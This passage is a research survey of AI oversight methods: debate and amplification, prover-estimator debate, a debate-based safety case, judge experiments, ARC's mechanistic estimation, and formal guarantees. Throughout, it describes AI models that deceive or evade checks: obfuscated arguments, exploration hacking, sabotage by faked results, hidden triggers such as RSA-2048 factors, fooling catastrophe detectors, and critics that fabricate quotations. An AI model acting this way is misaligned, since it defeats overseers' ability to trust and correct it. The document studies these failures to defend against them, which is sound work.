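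For bigger questions, the debaters narrow the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The two AIs trace through the function until they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

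### Why debate looked scalable

The main argument that debate scales comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The argument assumes a weak judge, whose working time can grow only as a fixed power of the problem's size. If a single AI hands over a solution, this judge can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. *AI safety via debate* proves that if two debaters play optimally, the judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

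Debate helps the judge so much because most of the possible arguments can go unread. If each debater can choose among 20 statements at every turn and a debate lasts ten turns, there are about 10 trillion possible debates. But if the honest debater has a good answer to everything the opponent might say, it wins whatever the opponent chooses, and the judge has to follow only the debate that takes place. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge doesn't even need to read all of that debate. The number of times the judge has to consult the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so it roughly doubles when a problem grows from a thousand symbols to a million.

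The original debate proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so more capable AIs would seem to bring real debates closer to the theory. Judged on these assumptions alone, debate would look scalable by design.

### The premises that the proof leaves out

To get from the proof to a trustworthy AI, supporters need further premises about models and people. Amplification needs most of the same ones.

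| Premise | Method that needs it | Whether greater capability makes it harder to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone can split the task into parts that a person can judge | Both | Probably, if the AI relies on knowledge it cannot put into steps |
| 2. An honest AI can find the right argument at reasonable cost | Both | Unclear, because the honest AI and its opponent both improve |
| 3. Training reaches the intended equilibrium | Debate | Probably, if the AI can influence its own training |
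| 4. Distillation preserves alignment | Amplification | Probably, because people find the new model harder to inspect |
| 5. Human errors are not systematic | Both | Yes, because a more persuasive AI can exploit them better |

The first premise fails for what Christiano calls inaccessible information. The equilibrium in the third premise is a pair of strategies from which neither debater could gain by switching alone. The proof shows that honesty wins at that equilibrium, but it doesn't show that training reaches it.

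The assumption most specific to amplification concerns distillation. People may have good reason to trust the team's answers, because a person chose the questions and could inspect each part. But the new model learns only to reproduce those answers, and might do so while pursuing some other goal. If each round had an independent 1% chance of producing a model with a hidden goal, the risk over fifty rounds would be about 40%. A few successful rounds with weak models would therefore provide little reassurance.

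Human errors do much less damage if they are random. A judge who picks the wrong side by accident in 10% of debates still rewards honesty far more often than dishonesty, and the errors largely average out over training. If the judge instead errs in 10% of debates because they favor long speeches, the debaters will learn to make longer speeches, and the error rate will rise.

### Obfuscated arguments

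Early experiments cast doubt on the second premise, that an honest debater can find the right argument with reasonable effort. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts that Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people around 2020, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Barnes then described how a dishonest debater can win even when both sides know that its argument contains a mistake.

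Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is a prime number. A quick test shows that it isn't, without revealing what divides it. Alice splits the possible divisors, from 2 to 92, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, and he has to challenge that one. The number is small enough for him to search, and he finds that 8,633 is 89 × 97. If the number were the product of two random 300-digit primes that Alice didn't know either, the quick test would still work, but no publicly known method would find the divisors in a practical amount of time.

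If Bob guesses, he picks the false statement one time in ten. Alice then splits the range that statement covers into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. After five rounds, the chance that he has picked the false statement every time is one in 100,000. In nearly every debate, the judge sees him challenge a true statement and lose.

Amplification has the same problem. If ten copies of a model each searched one range and found nothing, their answers would together support the false conclusion. Greater capability doesn't clearly help, because Bob could search more ranges but Alice could also pose a harder problem.

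In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out their whole argument in a form people could judge. An honest debater could then win efficiently. But the AI programmer in the earlier example would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, so the method loses much of debate's appeal.

### Prover-estimator debate and its stability condition

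Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a way to keep the narrowing while making Bob's job easier. He no longer has to locate the mistake, only to give reasonable odds on where it might be. A debate has four steps:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for whether those claims are true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
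4. The debate repeats with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named and loses if it was wrong in the opposite direction. In the last round, the protocol compares his probability with human judgement. In earlier rounds, it compares his probability for a claim with what his new probabilities for its parts imply.

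In the large-number example, Bob gives each of Alice's ten statements a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice can only guess which statement to pick. Suppose she says that 90% is too low for the one she picks, and a person could check its range. She would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so on average she would gain nothing.

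Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average gain from lying close to zero, while using only moderately more computation than she does. The amount of extra computation depends heavily on how many parts Alice splits each claim into. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so practical debates would need to split claims into only a few parts.

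The proof shows that a suitable estimator, Bob, exists, but gives no practical way to find him. The construction repeatedly corrects his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody could obtain without exponential computing power. So although the protocol is a strong response to obfuscated arguments, developers still need ordinary training to produce a good estimator.

The protocol also makes an honest Alice's task harder, because Bob can attack a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every part. She therefore needs an argument that can withstand small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing.

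For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 1,000 steps and fails when any one of them fails, ρ is 1,000. A 0.1% chance of error in each step could then be enough to make the argument fail every time, because exactly one step could be wrong each time.

Stability also affects how many debates training requires. In the older protocol, with five rounds of ten claims each, a Bob who guessed would expose a mistake about once in 100,000 debates. In the new protocol, with five rounds and a ρ of 4, roughly 1,000 debates would be enough to give a useful training signal.

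If Alice has no stable argument for a correct answer, the protocol rejects it. This keeps the protocol safe but makes it less competitive, especially if the most valuable knowledge of advanced AI depends on long, delicate arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that such arguments occur mainly in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof instead.

Their July 2026 version also corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error. An evaluator who relies on a proof should therefore ask who has checked it.

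### A safety case that lists the assumptions

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have carried out much of this audit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI that is slightly better than people at AI research. The AI works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. The paper focuses on the danger that the AI sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

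The argument has four main claims:

| Claim | What could make it false | Research it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the AI close to the equilibrium of the debate game | The AI avoids trying some strategies so that training cannot reinforce them ("exploration hacking") | Ways to show that the AI is not passing up large rewards, and test models that do so on purpose |
| Near that equilibrium, the AI is rarely wrong | Obfuscated or unstable arguments, or systematic human error | Better debate protocols and studies of when judges go wrong |
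| The error rate stays low during use | The AI meets new situations, or behaved well only because it was in training | Continued training during use, and ways to detect bad behaviour in advance where that is not enough |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | The AI coordinates its errors or misleads people subtly over time | Analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and defences against coordination |

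The second claim takes the most work to defend, because nobody can directly check the answers of a superhuman AI. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge about each path. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

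Obfuscated arguments would make debate's answers differ from those of the full procedure. The full procedure could also be wrong if some truths can be learned only from long experience, such as which research projects are promising. A dishonest debater might use the same term in different senses in different parts of an argument. Prover-estimator debate has no safeguard against this, since the judge sees only the final claim on one path.

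The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the AI takes and how many sabotage would require. If the AI takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, that makes ten bad actions on average, which is acceptable only if sabotage would require many more. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as it could. The argument fails if one bad action could cause a catastrophe, which they expect to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. Their sketch could still cover an AI that helps people align its successors, and debate would not have to scale without limit for that use.

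They don't think current techniques make the argument strong, and they single out exploration hacking as a major gap. If the AI never tries a good counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn of it, debate cannot reward that counterargument. The debaters could then appear to have reached an equilibrium while both play badly.

*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains how the institute's alignment team uses such gaps to organise research. The team breaks the overall safety claim into problems precise enough for a theorem or a clean experiment, then funds many parallel attempts at each. Pfau sees this as a middle way between testing alone, which cannot cover every case in advance, and a complete proof that a model meets its specification, which seems too hard. Theory should show that the method is safe once training has converged, and experiments should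 show that it has converged. He hopes most of the problems would still matter if a different oversight method replaced debate.

Pfau also describes a failure that judging one answer at a time could miss. Each answer from an AI research assistant might be reasonable, but together the answers steer people away from a line of research the assistant is hiding. Splitting a safety claim into parts helps only if someone also looks for dangers that no single part contains.

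Safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that safety cases for AI concentrate on whether a finished system is safe to deploy. In aviation, they argue, engineers make a system safe through careful decisions throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. The debate sketch is less open to this objection than most, because its central evidence concerns the training method. But it starts from a pre-trained model, so the developer's earlier choices get little scrutiny.

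### Experiments with human and AI judges

Before 2025, the most encouraging experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. Typically, the judge answered questions about a story without reading it, while the debaters could quote from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports that earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved accuracy on such questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were wrong after 12% of debates, compared with 22% of "consultancies", in which a single AI argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. Most of the mistakes in debates happened because the debater with the correct answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. The assumption that an honest debater can find the right argument therefore sometimes failed, even when the debater could read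 the story containing the evidence.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further and trained the debaters. The initial model won an estimated 31% of its debates against other versions, and the fully trained one won 67%. Judges also became more accurate, so at that level of skill, the debaters were not mainly learning to mislead.

Newer experiments test more directly whether human errors are systematic. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of a more specific question. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after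 they read the debate, but barely changed after a consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's verdicts, and giving confident ones more weight, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

Debate evidently corrected some false beliefs, which supports the premise. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and nobody had trained these debaters to exploit their judges.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. A small Gemma model fell from 72% to 48%. This is a problem for the safety case, because Buhl and colleagues expect an AI that simulates human judges to provide the training rewards, and that simulation needs to be free of large systematic errors of its own.

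Using more judges helps only if they err in different ways. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, outnumbered judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

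In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. To exploit human weaknesses, they then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

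The study was too small to establish an effect for any one technique. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so the shift in ordinary debates could be smaller. An honest debater could use the same techniques, and the experiment did not test what happens when both sides do. Even so, presentation changed the verdict in a predictable direction, and training can exploit that kind of error. Debaters trained to persuade would probably exploit it better than these did. The proofs about debate do not limit how large this kind of error can be, so anyone who expects human judges to cope with far more persuasive AI is relying on hope.

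Little of the experimental success comes from the long, narrowing debates that the theory relies on. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of a debater with a weaker judge. In those three, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique may be an inexpensive and useful safeguard, but its success is not evidence that people can judge hard tasks by splitting them into parts. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later write-up of the work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of ability. People could fall below such a threshold on tasks far beyond them, and they will not improve as quickly as the AI does.

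A separate question is whether training reaches the intended equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues, whose debate training slowed reward hacking in mathematics, matched solvers from one point in training against critics from slightly earlier and later points. Neither side clearly kept improving after about 40% of the training, and the researchers saw no sign of strategies cycling. Training had apparently settled, but not in a state where both sides were honest. Because the critic earned reward when the judge rejected a solution, it learned to find fault with almost everything, even when instructed to confirm correct answers. It also made up quotations when the judge was weakened.

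In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions when trained to do so directly. Knowing the answer was evidently easier than finding an argument that convinced the judge, which is further evidence against assuming that honest arguments are easy to find.

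Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate using questions about long passages. The prover and estimator were both Llama models with 1 billion parameters, and stronger AI models stood in for the human judge. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play instead of becoming truthful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the small scale is not the whole explanation. Their experiment is too limited to show that, because the prover received at most about 20 updates and the estimator learned from a separate accuracy score instead of the theory's rewards. Training a larger model for longer on the original rewards would be a much better test of whether developers can find the estimator that the theorem proves exists.

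## Finding the empirical assumptions in ARC's search for mechanistic explanations

Debate and amplification both rely on people to recognise a good argument. Since 2022, ARC has worked on an approach that would not need people to follow the AI's reasoning. A computer program would use a mathematical explanation of how a neural network works to predict what the network will do. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. ARC first wanted such explanations largely for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem behind the diamond in the vault. It now mainly hopes to use them to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic.

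In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explains that ARC's approach is meant to avoid assuming that the details of training affect how well a model generalises. Most alignment research depends on this assumption because it adjusts those details in the hope that the model will generalise well. Christiano thinks ARC's methods would probably work even if every competitive form of reinforcement learning led to training-gaming, in which a model pursues whatever behaviour training will reward. But ARC's plan does rely on other assumptions.

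### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe nobody has seen

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple scheme. Developers build a catastrophe detector, such as a team of AI models that examines each output at length. They search for kinds of input on which the model they are training sets off the detector, then train the model not to. The scheme could fail because a model smarter than the detector could fool it, or because a catastrophe might be too rare to find. If a model would cause a catastrophe on one in a trillion inputs, developers could run it a billion times and would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

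ARC's main work addresses the rarity, a problem it calls low probability estimation. In 2026 a researcher at ARC, speaking personally and not for the organisation, described the plan in four steps:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it appears in the network.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a program that estimates how the network behaves.
3. Combine the program with a description of the inputs the AI will meet, and estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
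4. Train the network to make that estimate smaller.

Knowledge of structure could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the detector goes off only when an output meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If developers know from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities and get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the combination directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas ARC reckons that about three million would be enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. Those estimates would be very rough, since a million samples would contain only about one example of each condition, but even a hundred times as many samples would be far fewer than 10¹⁸.

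This saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. An AI that was waiting for a signal to act might meet all three whenever it saw the signal. If the signal appeared in one input in a million, the true probability of catastrophe would be a trillion times the estimate. An explanation is useful for safety only if it reveals this kind of dependence.

### What "mechanistic" means, and why there should be something to find

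ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure rather than generalised from examples. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rule applies to the network's parts as well as to its outputs.

Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which allow about a million combinations, and the explanation suggests only that its outputs average 0. The program tries 100 combinations and gets 1 every time. An opinion pollster would conclude that the average is close to 1, but the mechanistic estimate is about 0.0001, because the program counts the 100 outputs it has seen and still assumes that the rest average 0. This guards against an AI that behaves well whenever somebody tests it. The program can raise its estimate only if the explanation gives a reason why the other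 outputs would also be 1.

This requires that there always be a reason. ARC believes there is, and calls this the no-coincidence principle. If a computation does something a simple calculation would make very unlikely, ARC expects some structure to account for it. Take a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. Someone who treats the two pairs as independent will predict an output of 1 a sixteenth of the time on random inputs. The true figure is an eighth, because *x*₂ appears in both pairs.

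David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of it. He finds the principle dubious but somewhat plausible. The example that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture, which holds that square grids of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places exist at every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed a simple explanation.

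Researchers can also look for counterexamples among neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar (2025) proposes testing a formal version of the principle on a class of wide random networks, which are promising because their outputs are nearly independent.

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

In 2025 ARC gave itself a more definite target, the matching sampling principle. Someone who runs a network on *N* random inputs and averages the outputs will have an expected squared error of

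σ² / *N*,

where σ² is the variance of the outputs. The principle says that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least this well with about the same amount of computing. The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network, but the explanation can't be much longer than the network itself. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

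Matching sampling would not be enough to detect rare catastrophes. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸ and the estimator has enough compute for a million samples, the formula allows a typical error of 10⁻¹², so an estimator that always answered "zero" would pass. ARC hopes that an estimator that can match sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they contain so much structure. This is a separate assumption about trained networks.

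The basic principle is only that an explanation exists. A more useful version, "train and explain", is that a second algorithm can build the explanation while training runs, in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If explaining took as long as training, the overhead would be 100%, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. An overhead that stays at 100% would count as scalable, but it is five times what OpenAI's monitoring adds to its riskiest internal work, and the principle also allows a much larger multiple.

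### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that the plan's success depends mainly on two assumptions. The first, which he thinks is very likely, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was.

His argument for the riskier bet comes from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated behaviour, so perhaps it could also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. The analogy is encouraging, but the search would need a score for how good an explanation is, whereas developers can train a network with only a score for its behaviour. ARC does not yet have such a score for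 explanations that works on ordinary trained networks.

Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI at about 10%. Those goals include applying its methods to models trained on real-world data, which requires more than winning the two bets.

### Watching the whole of training

Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. Nobody has shown that ordinary training does this, but ARC assumes the worst and plans to record each piece of structure as training creates it.

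The plan therefore needs access to training from the start. Matolcsi thought the plan could fail if a developer wanted to keep improving a base model it had trained years earlier, and that ARC might then have to ask the developer to train a new model from scratch. An AI that kept learning while people used it would also need monitoring throughout its use.

### Modelling the inputs

Researchers can't learn from analysing a network how often people will ask it for homework help and how often for relationship advice. They have to measure that from samples, which seems to break ARC's rule against generalising from samples. The ARC researcher answers that training has optimised the network to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the natural world to do so, so sampling is safe for learning about the world but not about the network. This is reasonable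 for homework questions but less convincing for inputs from attackers or other AI systems, which may well have been designed to mislead.

Matolcsi thought ARC was most likely to fail at separating facts about the world from facts about the network. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, which nobody could discover by studying the network. An explanation of the model therefore has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But if it also includes "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as one, it is useless for safety. In 2025 Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts could be left unexplained.

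Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting such as a chess program, including how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning. The method may leave only facts about outside data unexplained, and it should favor simple facts. An example of a simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

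This makes ARC's approach easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure in a purely computational setting by calling some behaviour a brute fact. But Christiano accepts that separating what a model has learned about its data from how it computes still needs substantial work, and ARC has spent little time on it. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method could avoid the problem.

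An AI could also choose a signal that is almost impossible to include in the inputs. Suppose it behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Any ordinary description of future inputs would give the correct factors an extremely small probability. Matolcsi expected the resulting warning to be too weak to distinguish from noise. ARC accepts that it would need descriptions of inputs that nobody can generate. "The two factors of this number" is one, but ARC has not shown how to use such a description in training.

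### Defining good behaviour

The plan's last step is to train against the estimate, so something has to determine which outputs are bad. ARC needs a mathematically defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, though it could be too slow for everyday use. The function must also distinguish making the world good from making the user think the world is good. The ARC researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

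If a catastrophe detector provides the score, a smart model may be able to fool it. ARC's proposed defence is mechanistic anomaly detection, in which researchers would explain why the detector normally stays silent, then flag any case where it is silent for a different reason. In the vault example, the camera normally shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If the camera shows it because the AI has replaced the footage, that explanation no longer applies and the case would be flagged.

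Matolcsi doubted that anyone could separate dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. If a thief used tiny robots for the first time and the AI stopped the theft with tiny robots of its own, the diamond would be safe for a very unusual reason, and the method could raise a false alarm. An AI that schemed for power might behave well in training because this helped it gain power, then attack for the same reason, and the method could miss the attack.

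ARC has largely set anomaly detection aside while it works on finding explanations. Nobody has yet stated the anomaly detection problem as a precise conjecture, and the researcher who described the 2026 plan could not say how the detection would work. Christiano suggests using the estimator to estimate the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong. That probability should jump when an AI tries to take over, unless the AI could also deceive the investigators. Until ARC has a defence against such deception, even an excellent estimate of how often the detector goes off would not catch an AI that has learned to keep it from going off.

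### Results on random and trained networks

The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, describes a way to estimate the average output of a simple layered network with random weights without running it. The method starts with the known statistics of the inputs and works out the means, variances, correlations and more complicated statistics of each layer in turn. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling.

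The advantage was even greater for rare outputs. A million samples are almost useless for estimating the probability of an event that happens once in 100 million runs. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's program sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%. It often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not tuned it for the hardware. It also performed worse on deeper networks. In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning contests, held a public contest on the problem using networks with 32 layers. One entrant found that a related method did worse than sampling at that depth.

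ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same general approach to other random problems. The approach alternates between calculating one step exactly and simplifying the result to keep it manageable. In a trained network, this simplification may throw away the details that matter. ARC compares the random case to the first step of a proof by induction, but it still has to show how to update an explanation after each step of training.

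Results on trained networks are much weaker. In 2024 ARC tested low probability estimation on small language models. Hilton recounts in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods using the models' internals beat plain sampling. But they did not beat simpler methods based on red-teaming, which search for inputs that produce the rare output and then correct for having searched. ARC's approach could still be needed, because red-teaming should fail on triggers that nobody can find, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

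ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC measures understanding by how many bits of surprise remain after an explanation, meaning how much about the network still looks like a coincidence. An explanation is full if that number is no larger than the number of bits training used to select the network.

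The researchers studied a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers. They divided its possible inputs into regions and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They counted about 40 bits of surprise, 22 of them from two pairs of almost exactly equal quantities. Training plausibly had to produce those near-equalities, so the researchers consider this network fully understood. They also more or less understand one with 32 parameters.

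ARC's researchers have not understood a 432-parameter network well enough to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does. The network finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time, and they worked out roughly what five of its 16 internal units do. Sampling is hard to match here because it takes so little computation. Running the network 10,000 times takes under 30 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second, and gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

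A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claimed to have calculated this network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The commenter kept the code private and did not say how much compute the calculation used compared with sampling, so the claim does not show that the network meets ARC's standard. In August 2026 Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, still described such models as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

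### Whether ARC is looking for the right kind of explanation

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob liked many of ARC's ideas but thought the plan relied too heavily on one of them, the assumption that the best language for explaining networks would develop from statements about which quantities are independent. He saw little evidence for this and compared it to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's attempt to base all of physics on simple grid-based programs. He wanted ARC to test its ideas on real networks, for example by asking which independence assumptions describe how an image network represents cat fur.

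Hilton agreed with part of this. He was comfortable defending the search for some mathematical kind of explanation, because an AI will eventually use concepts that people have no words for. He called independence only a reasonable best guess, and said ARC had focused too much on narrower requirements. The matching sampling principle has since made the disagreement easier to settle, because it lets researchers judge an explanation by its estimates, whatever its form.

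Vaintrob also questioned whether a robust method has to avoid assumptions about real networks. Some of the most useful assumptions in physics hold under small changes to a system and fail only when something changes noticeably. If alignment researchers found similar assumptions, they could build a robust method without making it work in every imaginable case. An evaluator could then accept an empirical assumption if people would notice when it stopped being true.

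Matolcsi objected mostly to the size of the task. He gave the full plan about a 0% chance of success and recalled that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. He asked how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words ending in a threat to kill the user. A reply could end like that in countless unlikely ways. ARC usually answered that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own knowledge, but after a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not say what this meant. Hilton accepted that the plan was daunting but thought a mathematical theory of explanation would probably be useful even if the full plan failed.

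### Which assumptions get harder to meet

| Assumption | What it concerns | Whether greater capability makes it harder to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Every surprising behaviour of a computation has a compact explanation | Mathematics | No, if it is true of all computations |
| A search can find the explanation at a cost similar to training | Mathematics if claimed for every training method, otherwise trained networks | Unclear, because explanations might get harder to find faster than behaviours do |
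| An estimator that matches sampling everywhere does far better on trained networks | Trained networks | Unclear, because nobody has tested it on large ones |
| Someone can monitor all of training | Developers' practice | Probably, if AI keeps learning while in use |
| Samples are enough to model the AI's inputs | The outside world | Probably, if more inputs come from other AI systems |
| The score for good behaviour cannot be fooled | People and trained networks | Yes, unless anomaly detection or something like it works |

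Neither of Christiano's two bets requires the AI to be weak, so ARC's agenda has a better claim than most to be scalable by design. The last assumption leaves that claim incomplete, because if a capable AI can fool whatever provides the score, the plan has much the same problem as human feedback.

ARC's method does not yet work on a trained network with 432 parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger. Small networks are a useful early test because a method that kept failing on them would have little chance on large ones. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that if ARC's technical bet is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

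## Finding the empirical assumptions in proposals for formal guarantees

ARC looks for explanations because proving something about the inside of a large neural network is probably infeasible. Other researchers still seek proofs, some of them by leaving the network unexplained and trying to prove that its effects on the world will stay within agreed limits, whatever it does. Others want to build an AI without goals of its own, and offer a mathematical argument that a certain kind of training would produce one. Both agendas look scalable by design, so evaluators need to separate what each proof covers from the assumptions it depends on.

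### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that share three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI or its outputs against both and produces a certificate, which may be a proof that the specification holds or a proven upper limit on the chance of breaking it.

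Suppose an AI decides once a minute whether the cooling in a server room is on or off, and the specification is that the room stays between 15 °C and 30 °C. According to the world model, the room warms by 0 to 1 °C a minute with the cooling off and cools by 0 to 2 °C a minute with it on. A simple program, the gatekeeper, allows "off" only at 29 °C or below and "on" only at 17 °C or above. If the room starts within the limits, it will still be within them a minute later, and the AI has at least one permitted choice at every temperature. The same is true of each following minute, so the room never leaves the limits as long as the model is right.

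This proof covers every series of choices the AI could make, so it would apply equally to a broadly superhuman AI. The model only has to allow a range of temperatures that always contains the real one, rather than predict the exact temperature. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such a "sound overapproximation" is enough.

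### What the certificate presupposes

| Presupposition | How the server room could fail despite the proof | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The world model is accurate | Someone props a door open in a heatwave, and the room warms by 1.5 °C in a minute | A monitor that spots the mismatch and switches to a simple backup controller |
| The specification captures harm | The temperature stays within limits, but damp air ruins the servers | People audit the specification, and AI helps them find cases it misses |
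| Verification is affordable | The room becomes a national power grid, and nobody can finish the proof | AI finds the proof, and a small trusted program checks it |
| The hardware behaves as modelled | The thermometer reads 2 °C too low | Components that have proofs of their own and reveal tampering |
| People act only on certified outputs | An engineer bypasses the gatekeeper to save electricity | Rules on deployment, with certificates that outsiders can check |

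Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof of safety for *n* steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

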